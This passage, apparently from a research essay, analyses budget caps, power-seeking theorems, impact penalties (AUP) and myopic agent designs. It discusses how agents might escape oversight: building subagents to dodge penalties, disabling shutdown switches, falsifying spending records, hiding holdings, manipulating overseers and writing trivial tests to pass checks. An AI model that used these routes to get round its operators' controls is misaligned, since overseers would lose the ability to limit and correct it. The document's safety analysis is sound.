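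Plain subtraction works with this rule if every action has a predictable result, but it can fail if results are uncertain. Suppose an agent has 60 dollars and considers an action that costs 10. Afterwards it will need at least 20 dollars if things go well and at least 60 if they go badly, with equal chances. Including the first 10 dollars, the agent will need at least 50 on average, so the rule permits the action. But if things go badly, the agent will have 50 dollars left and need at least 60, so the rule will permit no further action.

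Brahmanage and Kumar replace subtraction with the update

δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ.

The agent's new budget is the minimum it needs from the new state plus the slack it had before. In the example the slack is 10 dollars, so the agent continues with 30 dollars if things go well and 70 if they go badly. It always has a permitted action, and the two outcomes cost at most 40 and 80 dollars, or 60 on average. The bad run can exceed the original budget by 20 dollars because the update adds the money saved in good runs to the budget for bad ones.

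They therefore prove that any policy that keeps to the permitted actions meets the cap in expectation. Their tests on 38 standard simulated tasks fit this, with average costs between 57% and 81% of the cap in the three groups of tasks. In one task, the average was 79% of the cap with a reported spread of 210 percentage points either way, which is possible only if some results were well over the cap. An operator who wants a hard budget can use the method for planning but needs a separate way to stop the agent at the cap.

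Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget by the number of remaining steps and uses the result as the limit for the next action:

τ_t = R_t / (T − t + ε),

where R_t is the remaining budget, T the total number of steps and ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The limit becomes stricter when conditions look risky. If the agent proposes an action that costs more than τ_t, a controller substitutes a cheaper one. An agent with 100 dollars and 50 steps may spend about 2 dollars on its first step, and about 4 on its twenty-sixth if it has spent nothing by then.

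Tomashevskiy proves that every action stays within its limit, assuming that the controller knows costs accurately and always has a substitute action within the limit. Such a substitute is easier to find for an AI agent that spends money than for a moving car, because the agent can often just do nothing. To bound the total, Tomashevskiy also assumes that the limits add up to no more than the budget, which can fail when an agent saves early on, because its later limits rise. This extra assumption isn't needed, because no step's limit exceeds the remaining budget, so if costs are accurate the balance can't fall below zero on any run.

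The experiments used simulated driving, and the cost measured how close the car came to other vehicles or to unsafe parts of the road. Across four tasks, the controller cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. This is evidence that filtering actions can work when conditions change, but the experiments didn't test limits on money or computation.

Adding a per-step limit to a total budget can restrict an agent much more than the total alone. In the tool example with 100 units and 1,000 rounds, the agent starts with a limit of 0.1 per round, so it can't spend the 0.5 per round needed to build the tool. Even if it saved everything, it couldn't start before round 800, when too few rounds would remain to make the tool worthwhile. Its best total falls from 576 to 244, the same as if the tool did not exist. The limit works only if the investment requires high spending per round. If the agent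 could build the tool over 200 rounds at 0.1 per round, it would stay within the limit and still collect 480.

### What a larger budget is worth

Let Π(B) be the set of policies that never spend more than B. A policy that never spends more than 100 dollars never spends more than 200 either, so Π(100) is contained in Π(200). An agent with the larger budget can still choose any policy it could choose with the smaller one, so its best attainable value can't be lower. If V*(B) is the best attainable value with budget B, then V*(B) ≤ V*(B′) whenever B < B′. The same argument works for caps on average cost.

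In *Welfare Maximization Algorithm for Solving Budget-Constrained Multi-Component POMDPs*, Vora, Grussing and colleagues (2023) prove for building maintenance that a larger budget never makes the best achievable result worse, because the planner can follow its old policy and leave the extra money unspent. They also show that each extra repair adds no more benefit than the one before in a simplified case where a component wears down by a fixed amount each step and a repair restores it fully. More money adds no benefit once the budget covers repairs in about half the steps.

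Returns don't always diminish so neatly. McMahan and Zhu show that under a limit on every run, a slight change in the budget can change the attainable value sharply. In the example with two actions, with reservation in force, the agent can attain nothing with a budget of 0.49, a reward of 0.5 with a budget of 0.5, and 0.8 once the budget reaches 1. Investment produces a different irregularity, as the tool example shows for a limit on every run:

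| Budget | Best plan | Total reward | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Use arm B, the cheap arm, until the money runs out | 80 | 4 |
| 40 | Build the tool and use it until the money runs out | 240 | 12 |
| 100 | Build the tool and use it in every remaining round | 576 | 0 |
| 500 | Use arm A, the expensive arm, throughout | 600 | 0 |

An extra unit of budget is worth three times as much at 40 units as at 20, because by 40 the agent has already paid for the tool and can spend any further money using it. Raising the budget from 68 units to about 473 then adds no value. This pattern disappears under an average cap, because the agent can randomise between a small and a large budget. Carrara and colleagues therefore rely on diminishing returns in their method.

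A smaller budget therefore limits what an agent can attain, including how much it can add to its holdings if the operator counts those as the reward. No goal or plan gets around the limit as long as the model includes all the agent's options. How much a budget restricts the agent depends on its size. In the example, cutting the budget from 400 units to 100 changes nothing, while cutting it from 68 to 30 reduces the attainable total by 79%. The argument also applies only to the best policy, which a real agent may not find. Lamb and colleagues found that their trained agents generally solved more tasks when they spent more, but also cite earlier work in which giving a search agent more tool calls did not by itself improve its results.

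The same inequality means that raising an agent's budget never makes it do worse if nothing else changes. The most it could gain from an increase from B to B′ is V*(B′) − V*(B). With a budget of 30 units, another 38 would raise the agent's total from 120 to 576. This is a precise case of Sienicki and Sienicki's conditional claim about the instrumental value of extra resources. An agent has a reason to want a larger budget if its current one prevents it from achieving more of its goal.

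As with bandits, no action in the models based on subtraction adds to the balance, so the agent can't act on its reason to seek a larger budget. If the operator added such actions to the MDP, for example asking for more money, exaggerating the difficulty of the task or altering the spending record, the best policy would include one of them whenever the expected gain outweighed the drawbacks, including the risk of being caught. The reason to seek a larger budget would weaken or disappear if that budget came with closer supervision or a harder task.

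Training can strengthen an agent's incentive to seek a larger budget. Some of the rewards that Lamb and colleagues compare penalise the agent, from its first action onwards, according to the share of the budget it has used. Using ten steps out of 20 then incurs a larger penalty than using ten out of 40, so a larger stated budget improves the agent's score even if it spends nothing extra. The researchers drew the budgets at random and their agents could not influence them, so the agents had no opportunity to learn to seek larger ones.

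An operator could also try to choose a budget at which a small increase is worth nothing. In the tool example, any budget between 68 and 473 units has this property. But at 68 units the agent already attains 576, only 4% less than it could with unlimited money.

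## The case against: a cap on spending is not a cap on gains

The ceilings for bandits and MDPs hold because every useful action uses up part of a fixed supply and no action adds to it. Critics of hard budgets object that gathering resources rarely works like this. An agent that succeeds at it gains more than it spends, and its power depends on what it ends up controlling.

Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 dollars pays 10 dollars for a web address that a company would buy for 5,000. The meter records 10 dollars, the same as if the agent had bought someone lunch and ended up controlling nothing. The agent can then keep the address, rent it out or swap it for something better without using any more of the budget.

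The earlier bookkeeping inequality still holds, but the operator sets only the budget B, and a capable agent will look for the purchases with the highest return. An operator who sets a budget of 100 dollars therefore knows how much money they can lose, but very little about how much the agent can gain.

### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a model in which an agent's resources can grow. They divide the universe into n regions, and the agent takes one action in each region at every step. Before acting, it divides its set of resources K among the regions, and it may leave some unallocated. The share K_i that it allocates to region i determines which actions it can take there, although doing nothing needs no resources. If region i is in state s_i and the agent takes action a_i, the region moves to a new state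 and the agent gets back a set of resources F_i(K_i, a_i, s_i), which may be smaller or larger than K_i. At the next step, the agent has

K′ = (unallocated resources) ∪ F_1(K_1, a_1, s_1) ∪ … ∪ F_n(K_n, a_n, s_n).

A strategy is feasible if, at every step, the agent allocates only resources it has, allocates each resource to at most one region, and takes only actions that its allocations make available. The agent chooses the feasible strategy that maximizes the sum of the values it attaches to the regions' final states.

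The agent can't use what it doesn't have, so feasibility is a kind of budget, but one that grows whenever the agent acquires something. K can also include machines and techniques that make new actions available, like the tool in the bandit example.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the term "cheap lunch" for a series of actions in one region that always returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at some point returns more. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve a better outcome elsewhere than it could without the region's resources. They prove that every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region. The agent can add the cheap lunch to its existing plan without making anything else worse, because it gets back at least the resources it uses. If the agent does care about the region, the result still holds as long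 as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose there.

They illustrate this with a toy world called the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn any bit to get one unit of energy, which ruins that bit permanently, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about a target region of four 0s and is indifferent to an inhabited region of four bits. Using only the target region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, which gives two 1s. If it instead burns all four bits of the inhabited region, it can flip every bit in the target region and get four 1s.

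Adding a budget to this example shows how much depends on what the meter counts:

| Limit | Most 1s in the target region | Inhabited bits the agent can burn while achieving this |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| 2 units of energy used | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 actions | 2 | 0 to 2 |

Under a cap on energy use, the agent doesn't need the inhabited region, since it can do equally well with the target region alone. But the cap doesn't protect the inhabited region, because burning bits uses no energy. The agent could burn all four bits there, use two units and keep the other two, and it would have a reason to do so if it expected the operator to raise the cap later. A cap on actions works better because it counts taking energy as well as using it.

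Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful agent indifferent to people would leave them alone only if taking their resources used up more than it gained. They find this implausible on Earth, where sunlight alone delivers about 10 million joules a day to each square metre of land. A budget that counted every act of taking as spending would make taking less worthwhile, but only if the meter recorded those acts.

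### Power as a range of options

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure an agent's power directly. They take a state s of an MDP, draw a reward function R at random, and work out the best the agent could do from s if R were its goal. They then average over many such draws:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V*_R(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can get starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

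Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, spread evenly between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in its choice forever, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. With ten states to choose from, its POWER is 10/11. An agent with two such states to choose from might spend $1 of a $100 budget on a password that gives it access to eight more. Its budget would fall by 1%, while its POWER would rise from 2/3 to 10/11.

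The main theorem in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concerns which actions most reward functions favour. Here, "most" is measured across all the ways of shuffling any given reward function's rewards among the states. Suppose the long-run outcomes available after one action include a match for every outcome available after another, plus more. Then, for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as favour the second.

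Suppose an agent can either let itself be shut down or stay on and settle in one of ten other states, and all eleven states have different rewards. Across all the ways of shuffling those rewards among the states, shutdown gets the highest reward in one out of eleven, and staying on is better in the other ten. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would tend to avoid shutdown. Running out of a hard budget also shuts the agent down, so the same count applies. If the agent could refill its budget and keep the ten states open, doing so would be better in ten shuffles out of eleven. If nothing could refill the budget and even waiting cost money, every course of action would end in the same shutdown, and the theorem would give no reason to expect one over another.

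The theorem covers only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents with γ close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but do not prove it. Their work therefore gives more direct support to the worry that an agent would resist the stop than to the worry that it would hoard resources.

### When the knapsack refills

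*Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (Kumar and Kleinberg, 2022) lets each pull of an arm raise or lower each budget by up to one unit. Running out of a resource no longer ends the process. If any budget falls below one unit, the learner must pull the null arm, which now adds to the budgets on average, until every budget is back to at least one unit. The starting budget can therefore be very small.

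In the earlier bandit example, arm A paid 0.6 and cost 0.5 per pull, while arm B paid 0.2 and cost 0.05. Suppose the null arm now earns 0.5 units of money per pull. With n pulls of the null arm and a starting budget of B, the ceiling is the solution of

maximise 0.6a + 0.2b

subject to 0.5a + 0.05b − 0.5n ≤ B and a + b + n = 1,000.

| Starting budget | Ceiling without refilling | Ceiling with refilling |
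|---|---|---|
| 100 | 244 | 360 |
| 10 | 40 | 306 |
| 1 | 4 | 301 |

Cutting the starting budget from 100 to 1 lowers the ceiling by 98% if the agent can't refill its budget, but by only 17% if it can. With refilling, the best plan is to spend roughly half the rounds earning money and the other half pulling arm A, so the agent is limited mainly by the number of rounds. With a starting budget of 1, doubling the number of rounds doubles the ceiling to about 601 with refilling, but leaves it at 4 without. The agent can't use its earnings to get more rounds, so a cap on the number of actions still works when a cap on money has lost most of its effect.

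An agent can get very close to these higher ceilings. Under a policy given by Kumar and Kleinberg, an agent that already knows what the arms do has an expected shortfall that stays below a constant, however many rounds there are. The policy keeps the balance near a target that starts high enough to make running out unlikely and falls towards the end, so that little money is left over. If the agent has to learn what the arms do, its shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

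Refilling also helps an agent when an adversary chooses the rewards and costs. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Replenishable Knapsacks*, assume that idling adds at least β to every budget in each round. They compare their method with the best single action an agent could repeat if it had no budget at all. With ρ = B/T as the starting budget per round, the method collects at least

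(ρ + β)/(1 + β)

of that action's total reward, minus some losses from learning. The reasoning is that an agent could take the best action with this probability and idle the rest of the time. The action uses at most 1 unit and idling returns at least β, so average use comes to at most ρ per round. With 1,000 rounds and a starting budget of 1, the guaranteed share is 0.1% if idling earns nothing and 33% if it earns 0.5 per round.

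A budget that refills steadily is much the same as a rate limit. Elumar and colleagues show that their spending schedule, which allows a total of ct after t rounds, is equivalent to a budget that starts empty and gains c every round.

### Gross and net accounting

An operator can decide whether an agent's earnings refill its budget. Suppose an agent starts with 100 dollars and earns 10% on each trade. Under net accounting, earnings refill the budget, so the agent can reinvest everything and has 100 × 1.1ⁿ dollars after n trades, or about 11,739 dollars after 50. Under gross accounting with a cap of 100 dollars, the first trade uses up the budget, the earnings don't refill it, and the agent stops with 110 dollars. Splitting the money into smaller trades wouldn't help, because 100 dollars of total spending at 10% still earns 10 dollars.

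The choice between gross and net accounting matters in practice because some AI agents have already run businesses at a profit. The 50 reinvested trades cost about 116,391 dollars in total, so a gross cap would have to be at least that high to permit them all. If each trade returns 10%, gains under a gross cap rise only in proportion to the cap, whereas under net accounting they grow exponentially with the number of trades. Gross accounting prevents this compounding but doesn't limit the return on a single purchase, so the web address would still bring in 5,000 dollars.

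Gross accounting makes an agent much less useful for work that involves spending money, getting it back and spending it again. Under a 100-dollar budget, a shopkeeping agent that buys 100 dollars' worth of stock and sells it for 110 can't restock. An agent organising a conference that pays a refundable 60-dollar deposit on a hall has only 40 dollars left to spend, even after it gets the deposit back. The operator could put 100 dollars in the account and cap total outlays separately at 5,000, which would let the trading agent end with at most 600 dollars at the same markup. But the operator would have to guess the right turnover in advance, and the cap would stop a thriving business at the same turnover as a failing one.

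A separate cap on holdings avoids some of this drawback. Suppose the operator uses net accounting but collects anything above 150 dollars after each trade. The agent reaches the cap on its fifth trade. From then on it trades with 150 dollars and hands over the 15 dollars it earns from each trade.

| Rule | Trades | Total outlays | Agent's final holdings | Paid to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
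| Net accounting | 50 | $116,391 | $11,739 | $0 |
| Gross cap of $100 | 1 | $100 | $110 | $0 |
| Gross cap of $5,000 | 19 | $5,000 | $600 | $0 |
| Net accounting, holdings capped at $150 | 50 | $7,361 | $150 | $686 |

Under the cap on holdings, the business keeps running and its profits go to the operator. The cap also covers gains that require no spending, such as a gift.

A cap on holdings isn't enough alone, though. In the Bit Universe, an agent that could hold only one unit of energy at a time could burn a bit of the inhabited region, use the energy, and repeat until nothing was left to burn. Limiting the total an agent acquires requires a gross cap as well.

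Holdings are also harder to measure than spending. A bank balance is easy to read, but a stolen password or a supplier's goodwill has no obvious price. An agent near a cap on holdings would therefore benefit from converting what it holds into forms that the cap doesn't count. Agents have taken resources from outside their allowance, and an operator who checks only the official account would miss those resources whether the cap is on spending or holdings.

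### Doubts about power-seeking

All this matters less if agents seldom seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the theorems give little reason to expect catastrophic power-seeking. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity requires agents to pursue resources so far that they permanently disempower humanity, which is a stronger claim than that resources help with many goals, or even that many agents pursue them. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

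Thorstad finds it plausible but unsurprising that an agent with no concern for people would take their resources, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares show. He compares this to grinding up coffee beans every morning because he cares little about them. The model doesn't explain why an agent would care so little about people. If the agent gave the inhabited region a large weight, the same mathematics would favour moving resources into that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had partly anticipated this objection. In their Bit Universe, an agent that cares about the inhabited region still changes or burns nearly every 0 there, whatever the inhabitants want. But this reply works only for agents whose goals are as crude as counting 1s.

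In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues against Turner and colleagues by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most shuffles of the rewards favour going there. If agents would go there, developers have an easy way to make them safe. If a sensible agent would instead treat Dreamland much like being shut down, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. The objection applies equally to budgets. If an agent that ran out of money entered a network of a hundred harmless states instead of stopping, ten shuffles in eleven would favour running out over refilling the budget and keeping ten states open.

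Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it has, and training doesn't pick those by shuffling. This is a strong objection to treating "most reward functions" as a probability. His evidence that training will produce decent goals is weaker. He asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. A model's answer in a conversation is limited evidence of what it would do over a long task with money and tools.

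This criticism does not refute the theorems or the claim that resources help with many goals. Thorstad also says it would be unsurprising if artificial agents tried to put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals. That is enough to support an operator's worry that an agent will run up charges on a cloud account.

Tarsney asks what one can predict about an agent's choices if its goals are unknown. By the simplest of his four definitions of power, one option gives more power than another if it offers every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and at least one more. He proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the option that gives more power. This result doesn't cover most real choices, because they involve giving something up.

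An observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals can't always rank its options by power. Tarsney proves this with an example with four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes just one outcome does better with the first option, which lets it avoid that outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that likes just one outcome does better with the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

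Tarsney's simplest definition ranks few cases, but it does rank a larger budget against a smaller one if nothing else changes, because the larger budget keeps every option the smaller one allowed and usually adds some. His result therefore supports the expectation that agents would tend to accept a free increase, and some might even take a small risk to get one. But spending $20 of a $100 budget on a server opens up some options and closes off others, so whether an agent would buy the server depends on its goals. Tarsney's work therefore gives less support to the prediction that agents will turn their budgets into holdings.

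Neither Thorstad's argument nor Tarsney's changes the arithmetic of the trading example. Under net accounting, an agent that trades only on its operator's instructions ends up with the same 11,739 dollars as one that wants the money for its own purposes.

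## The case for limiting the goal or its effects instead

A hard budget can leave an agent with a reason to gather more resources, so the operator has to keep blocking any attempt to get around it. Supporters of a third view would rather remove that reason by limiting the agent's goal or how much it changes the world.

### Goals an agent can finish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed giving advanced AI systems only "tasks". The online encyclopedia entry *Task (AI goal)*, on Arbital, defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible within a bounded part of space, in a limited time and with limited effort. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because one more paperclip is always an improvement.

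A goal can look like a limited task and still give an agent reason to keep working indefinitely. In Disney's film of the sorcerer's apprentice, Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps pouring until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick's utility is 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 p.m., and 0 otherwise. This goal has a single cauldron, a deadline and a maximum utility of 1. But the broomstick can never be certain that the cauldron is full, since its camera or memory might be faulty. Another bucket always makes success slightly more likely, so a broomstick that maximises expected utility keeps pouring.

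Suppose each bucket cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, so the chance is 10% after one bucket and 1% after two.

| Rule the broomstick follows | Buckets poured |
|---|---|
| Maximise the chance of success | No limit |
| The same, with a hard budget of 100 buckets | 100 |
| Accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success | 2 or more |
| Maximise the chance of success minus 0.001 per bucket | 3 |

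Under the hard budget of 100 buckets, the broomstick would still want a 101st, but that bucket would add less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to its chance of success, so almost any risk of being caught would outweigh the gain. With a budget of two buckets, a third would add 0.009. The complaint that a cap leaves an agent wanting more is therefore strongest when the budget is tight or the goal is open-ended, like making paperclips.

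Arbital's own remedy is the 95% rule, which treats all plans that pass as equally good, so the agent has no reason to keep seeking certainty. However, the rule sets only a minimum, so flooding the workshop passes, and so does a plan that fills the cauldron and destroys the world after 1 p.m. Arbital's *Mild optimization* adds that an agent able to modify itself might replace itself with a maximiser, since that would probably pass too.

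Turner later extended his power-seeking theorems to agents that choose at random among the outcomes they find good enough. In the earlier example with shutdown and ten other states, such an agent chooses shutdown only one time in eleven, averaged over all the ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Thorstad's objection to counting states applies here too, but the result shows that settling for "good enough" doesn't by itself make an agent indifferent to power.

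Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is a more cautious design. It picks at random from, say, the top 1% of the outcomes it could expect under some harmless baseline. No outcome can then become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline, so a one-in-a-billion chance of seizing a data centre would rise to at most one in ten million. An objection on Arbital is that some good long-run outcomes are also very unlikely under the baseline, so a quantilizer would tend to miss them.

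A developer who states a bounded goal in words also needs the model to keep to it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small language models to keep one or two quantities near a target for 100 steps while random changes pushed them away. The penalty for each unit outside a band around the target was ten times the reward for each unit consumed. The models often acted sensibly for tens of steps and then drifted into consuming far too much, particularly when they had several objectives to balance. Both models date from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about current agents.

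### A penalty on changes in ability

Another approach leaves the goal alone and penalises side effects. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed one such method, attainable utility preservation (AUP). Designers often specify a reward wrongly and need to correct it later. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many other goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

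The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Let Q_i(s, a) be the most the agent could score on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ mean doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

where R is its ordinary reward and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

For example, suppose an agent could score 10 on each of two auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and breaking into a data centre would raise these scores to 16 and 14. The changes add up to 10, which is half of the original total of 20, so with λ = 0.67 the break-in reduces the agent's reward by about 0.34. Unlike a cumulative budget, AUP penalizes the gain in ability even if the agent used few resources to get it.

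The penalty covers increases as well as decreases in what the agent can achieve, so that it also applies when the agent avoids shutdown. If doing nothing would lead to the agent being switched off, then hiding from its operators increases what it can achieve. A penalty on decreases alone would not apply to hiding.

The baseline for measuring an agent's effects also has to be chosen carefully. If the agent compared the world with its starting state, it would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then throw the vase away to cancel the penalty. Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

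Comparing an action with a one-step pause can miss delayed effects, though. Suppose the agent will be switched off in two steps unless it disables the switch. If it pauses now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now hardly changes what it can achieve. With the discount factor used, 0.996, the unscaled penalty is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. In small grid-based test worlds, a version of AUP without a model of the world disabled the switch for this reason. The remedy is to predict what would happen if the agent waited for several steps after acting or pausing.

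Encouragingly, as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough to discourage side effects in those tests, which suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. The weight λ is harder to choose. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the level, because finishing ended its chances of achieving any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

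Later designs weigh the penalty against the task reward differently. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks a similar term strictly above the task reward, so no amount of task reward can offset extra impact. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapt the penalty to language-model agents. They use scores from separate overseers and raise λ after each harmful outcome, which controls the average rate of harm but not the harm in every run.

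### Armstrong's subagent

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that an agent can keep its own power constant and build a subagent that becomes powerful instead. His *Appendix* to a series of posts on the problem gives an example in which a robot gets a reward when any robot stands on a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which is this world's equivalent of great power. The single auxiliary goal is to stand on a red button that robots can reach only by teleporting.

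The robot starts two moves from the nearest teleporter. Moving closer makes the red button easier to reach and moving away makes it harder, and AUP penalizes both. If the penalty is heavy, the robot zigzags slowly down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter. So far AUP works as intended.

But the robot can also build a second robot from nearby parts. It stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, so its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change and it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing for ever, which is never penalised because the penalty is measured against doing nothing. The second robot walks to a teleporter and jumps to the blue button. This plan is better if walking to the blue button would take the first robot at least three turns longer than building the second, which still needs time to reach a teleporter and jump.

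The loophole exists because the formula measures only what the first robot could achieve. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong describes a more general method. The agent programs its subagent to hold the agent's auxiliary scores steady if the agent ever pursues those goals, and to act freely otherwise. The agent has to give up some control, because if it could order the subagent to press the red button, its own score for that goal would rise. Armstrong also points out that an agent can evade the penalty without a subagent, by restricting its own future actions so that it never counts as able to do what it doesn't intend to do. He concludes that this mostly neutralises AUP's attempt to limit power.

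Turner took the objection seriously and replied by changing the formula. In place of auxiliary goals, he penalised the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal:

penalty = λ × max(E[V_R(s′)] − E[V_R(s″)], 0) / (V_R(s) − Q_R(s, ∅)).

Here V_R is the most reward the agent could get from a given state, s′ is the state after the action, and s″ is the state after a pause. The denominator, which is what the agent would lose by pausing once, keeps the penalty from shrinking as the agent becomes more capable. Turner reasoned that an agent gathers power to achieve its own goal. A subagent that made the blue button easier to reach would increase the penalty, and the agent would have no reason to build one that cancelled out that improvement.

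This deals with the red button, but the comparison with pausing leaves another loophole. Ofer, another participant in the discussion, pointed it out first, and Armstrong described how an agent could use it. Suppose the agent can finish building a subagent on day 10. It programs the subagent to wait a day if finished on day 10, but to start immediately if finished on day 11. The subagent then starts work on day 11 whether or not the agent pauses for a day during construction. Each day of building looks no better than a pause, so the penalty is zero throughout. Once the subagent is running, the agent can avoid all further penalties by doing nothing.

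Turner broadly agreed that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can undermine AUP. He thought a better design might solve the problem, as better designs had for earlier objections, but accepted that this one had survived several improvements. His reply answers Armstrong's original example but not the general argument. Turner has since given a more basic warning that rewards shape an agent during training but don't necessarily become what it wants. Even a perfect penalty might therefore not produce an agent that dislikes having an impact.

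### An agent that cares only about the present episode

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit an agent's goal to maximising its reward in the current episode. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and awards rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and any remaining rewards in it are zero.

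The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode's rewards are final, so any money made outside would come too late to be of use. The episode's time limit works like a budget of actions, but the argument doesn't depend on that budget being small. An agent with lasting goals and 100 dollars per task could save some of the money for the next task, but this agent has no reason to.

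The argument depends on what the agent believes about its reward. Its rewards are stored in the computer's memory, so it might come to believe that its reward is whatever the memory contains, rather than what the operator awarded. It could then try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later alter the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both beliefs fit the agent's experience equally well.

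Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory to predict events within an episode. A model that needs ℓ cells of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, ten extra cells reduce a model's starting weight by a factor of 1,024. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards should need extra cells to track those events. Cohen and colleagues prove that from some point on the agent will use only harmless models, with a probability that approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

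The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models the agent considers, that accurate but harmful models always need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. It also assumes a room that lets no information out. The first assumption requires the agent to simulate the whole world, so nobody could build the agent as described. Cohen and colleagues offer only suggestive evidence for the memory assumption. Better-performing agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger simulated environments.

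The guarantee also applies only in the long run. For early episodes, there is an informal argument that the agent would learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world. Even if that is right, the agent would have a reason to give the operator convincing answers instead of correct ones. A sealed agent also can't book a hall or pay a supplier, so this design suits research questions better than organising a conference.

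In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe an agent similar to this one that developers can train. Each step earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and rewards from later steps don't count. They prove that this gives the agent an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not later ones. In one test, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training, unlike MONA, taught it to write tests that were correct but too simple, for example with the same right output every time, which made it trivial to write a program that passed them.

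Under this method, training would encourage an agent to rent a server if the overseer approved of the plan, but not merely because servers turn out to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still manipulate the overseer and would miss good strategies that no overseer understands. The method stops training from encouraging long schemes, but it does not guarantee that the agent has none.

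### A price on the agent's own thinking

*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a blog post, proposes that an agent's preferences should include how much computation it uses. The agent then has a reason to stop searching for a better plan, because searching uses computation it prefers to conserve. The street-lamp engineer's penalty on resource use was an early version of this idea.

The post compares planning to a machine that sells tickets, each with a random number between 0 and 1. The player may buy any number of tickets but can cash in only the best one. If the best so far is x, another ticket improves it by (1 − x)²/2 on average, so at a price of c per ticket the player should stop once x reaches 1 − √(2c). At a price of 0.02, the player stops at 0.8, after five tickets on average. At 0.0002, the player stops at 0.98, after about 50. The player is maximising throughout, but settles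 for a good enough ticket because each one has a price. An agent with such a preference might switch itself off once further thinking was no longer worthwhile.

The most obvious way for an agent to avoid a penalty on computation is to delegate, since computation on another machine may not count. According to the post, even a crude penalty makes the agent search less, and so makes it less likely to find a way around the penalty. But once the agent escapes the penalty, it searches harder and has no reason to return. If the chance of escape is 0.1% per step, the cumulative chance is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000.

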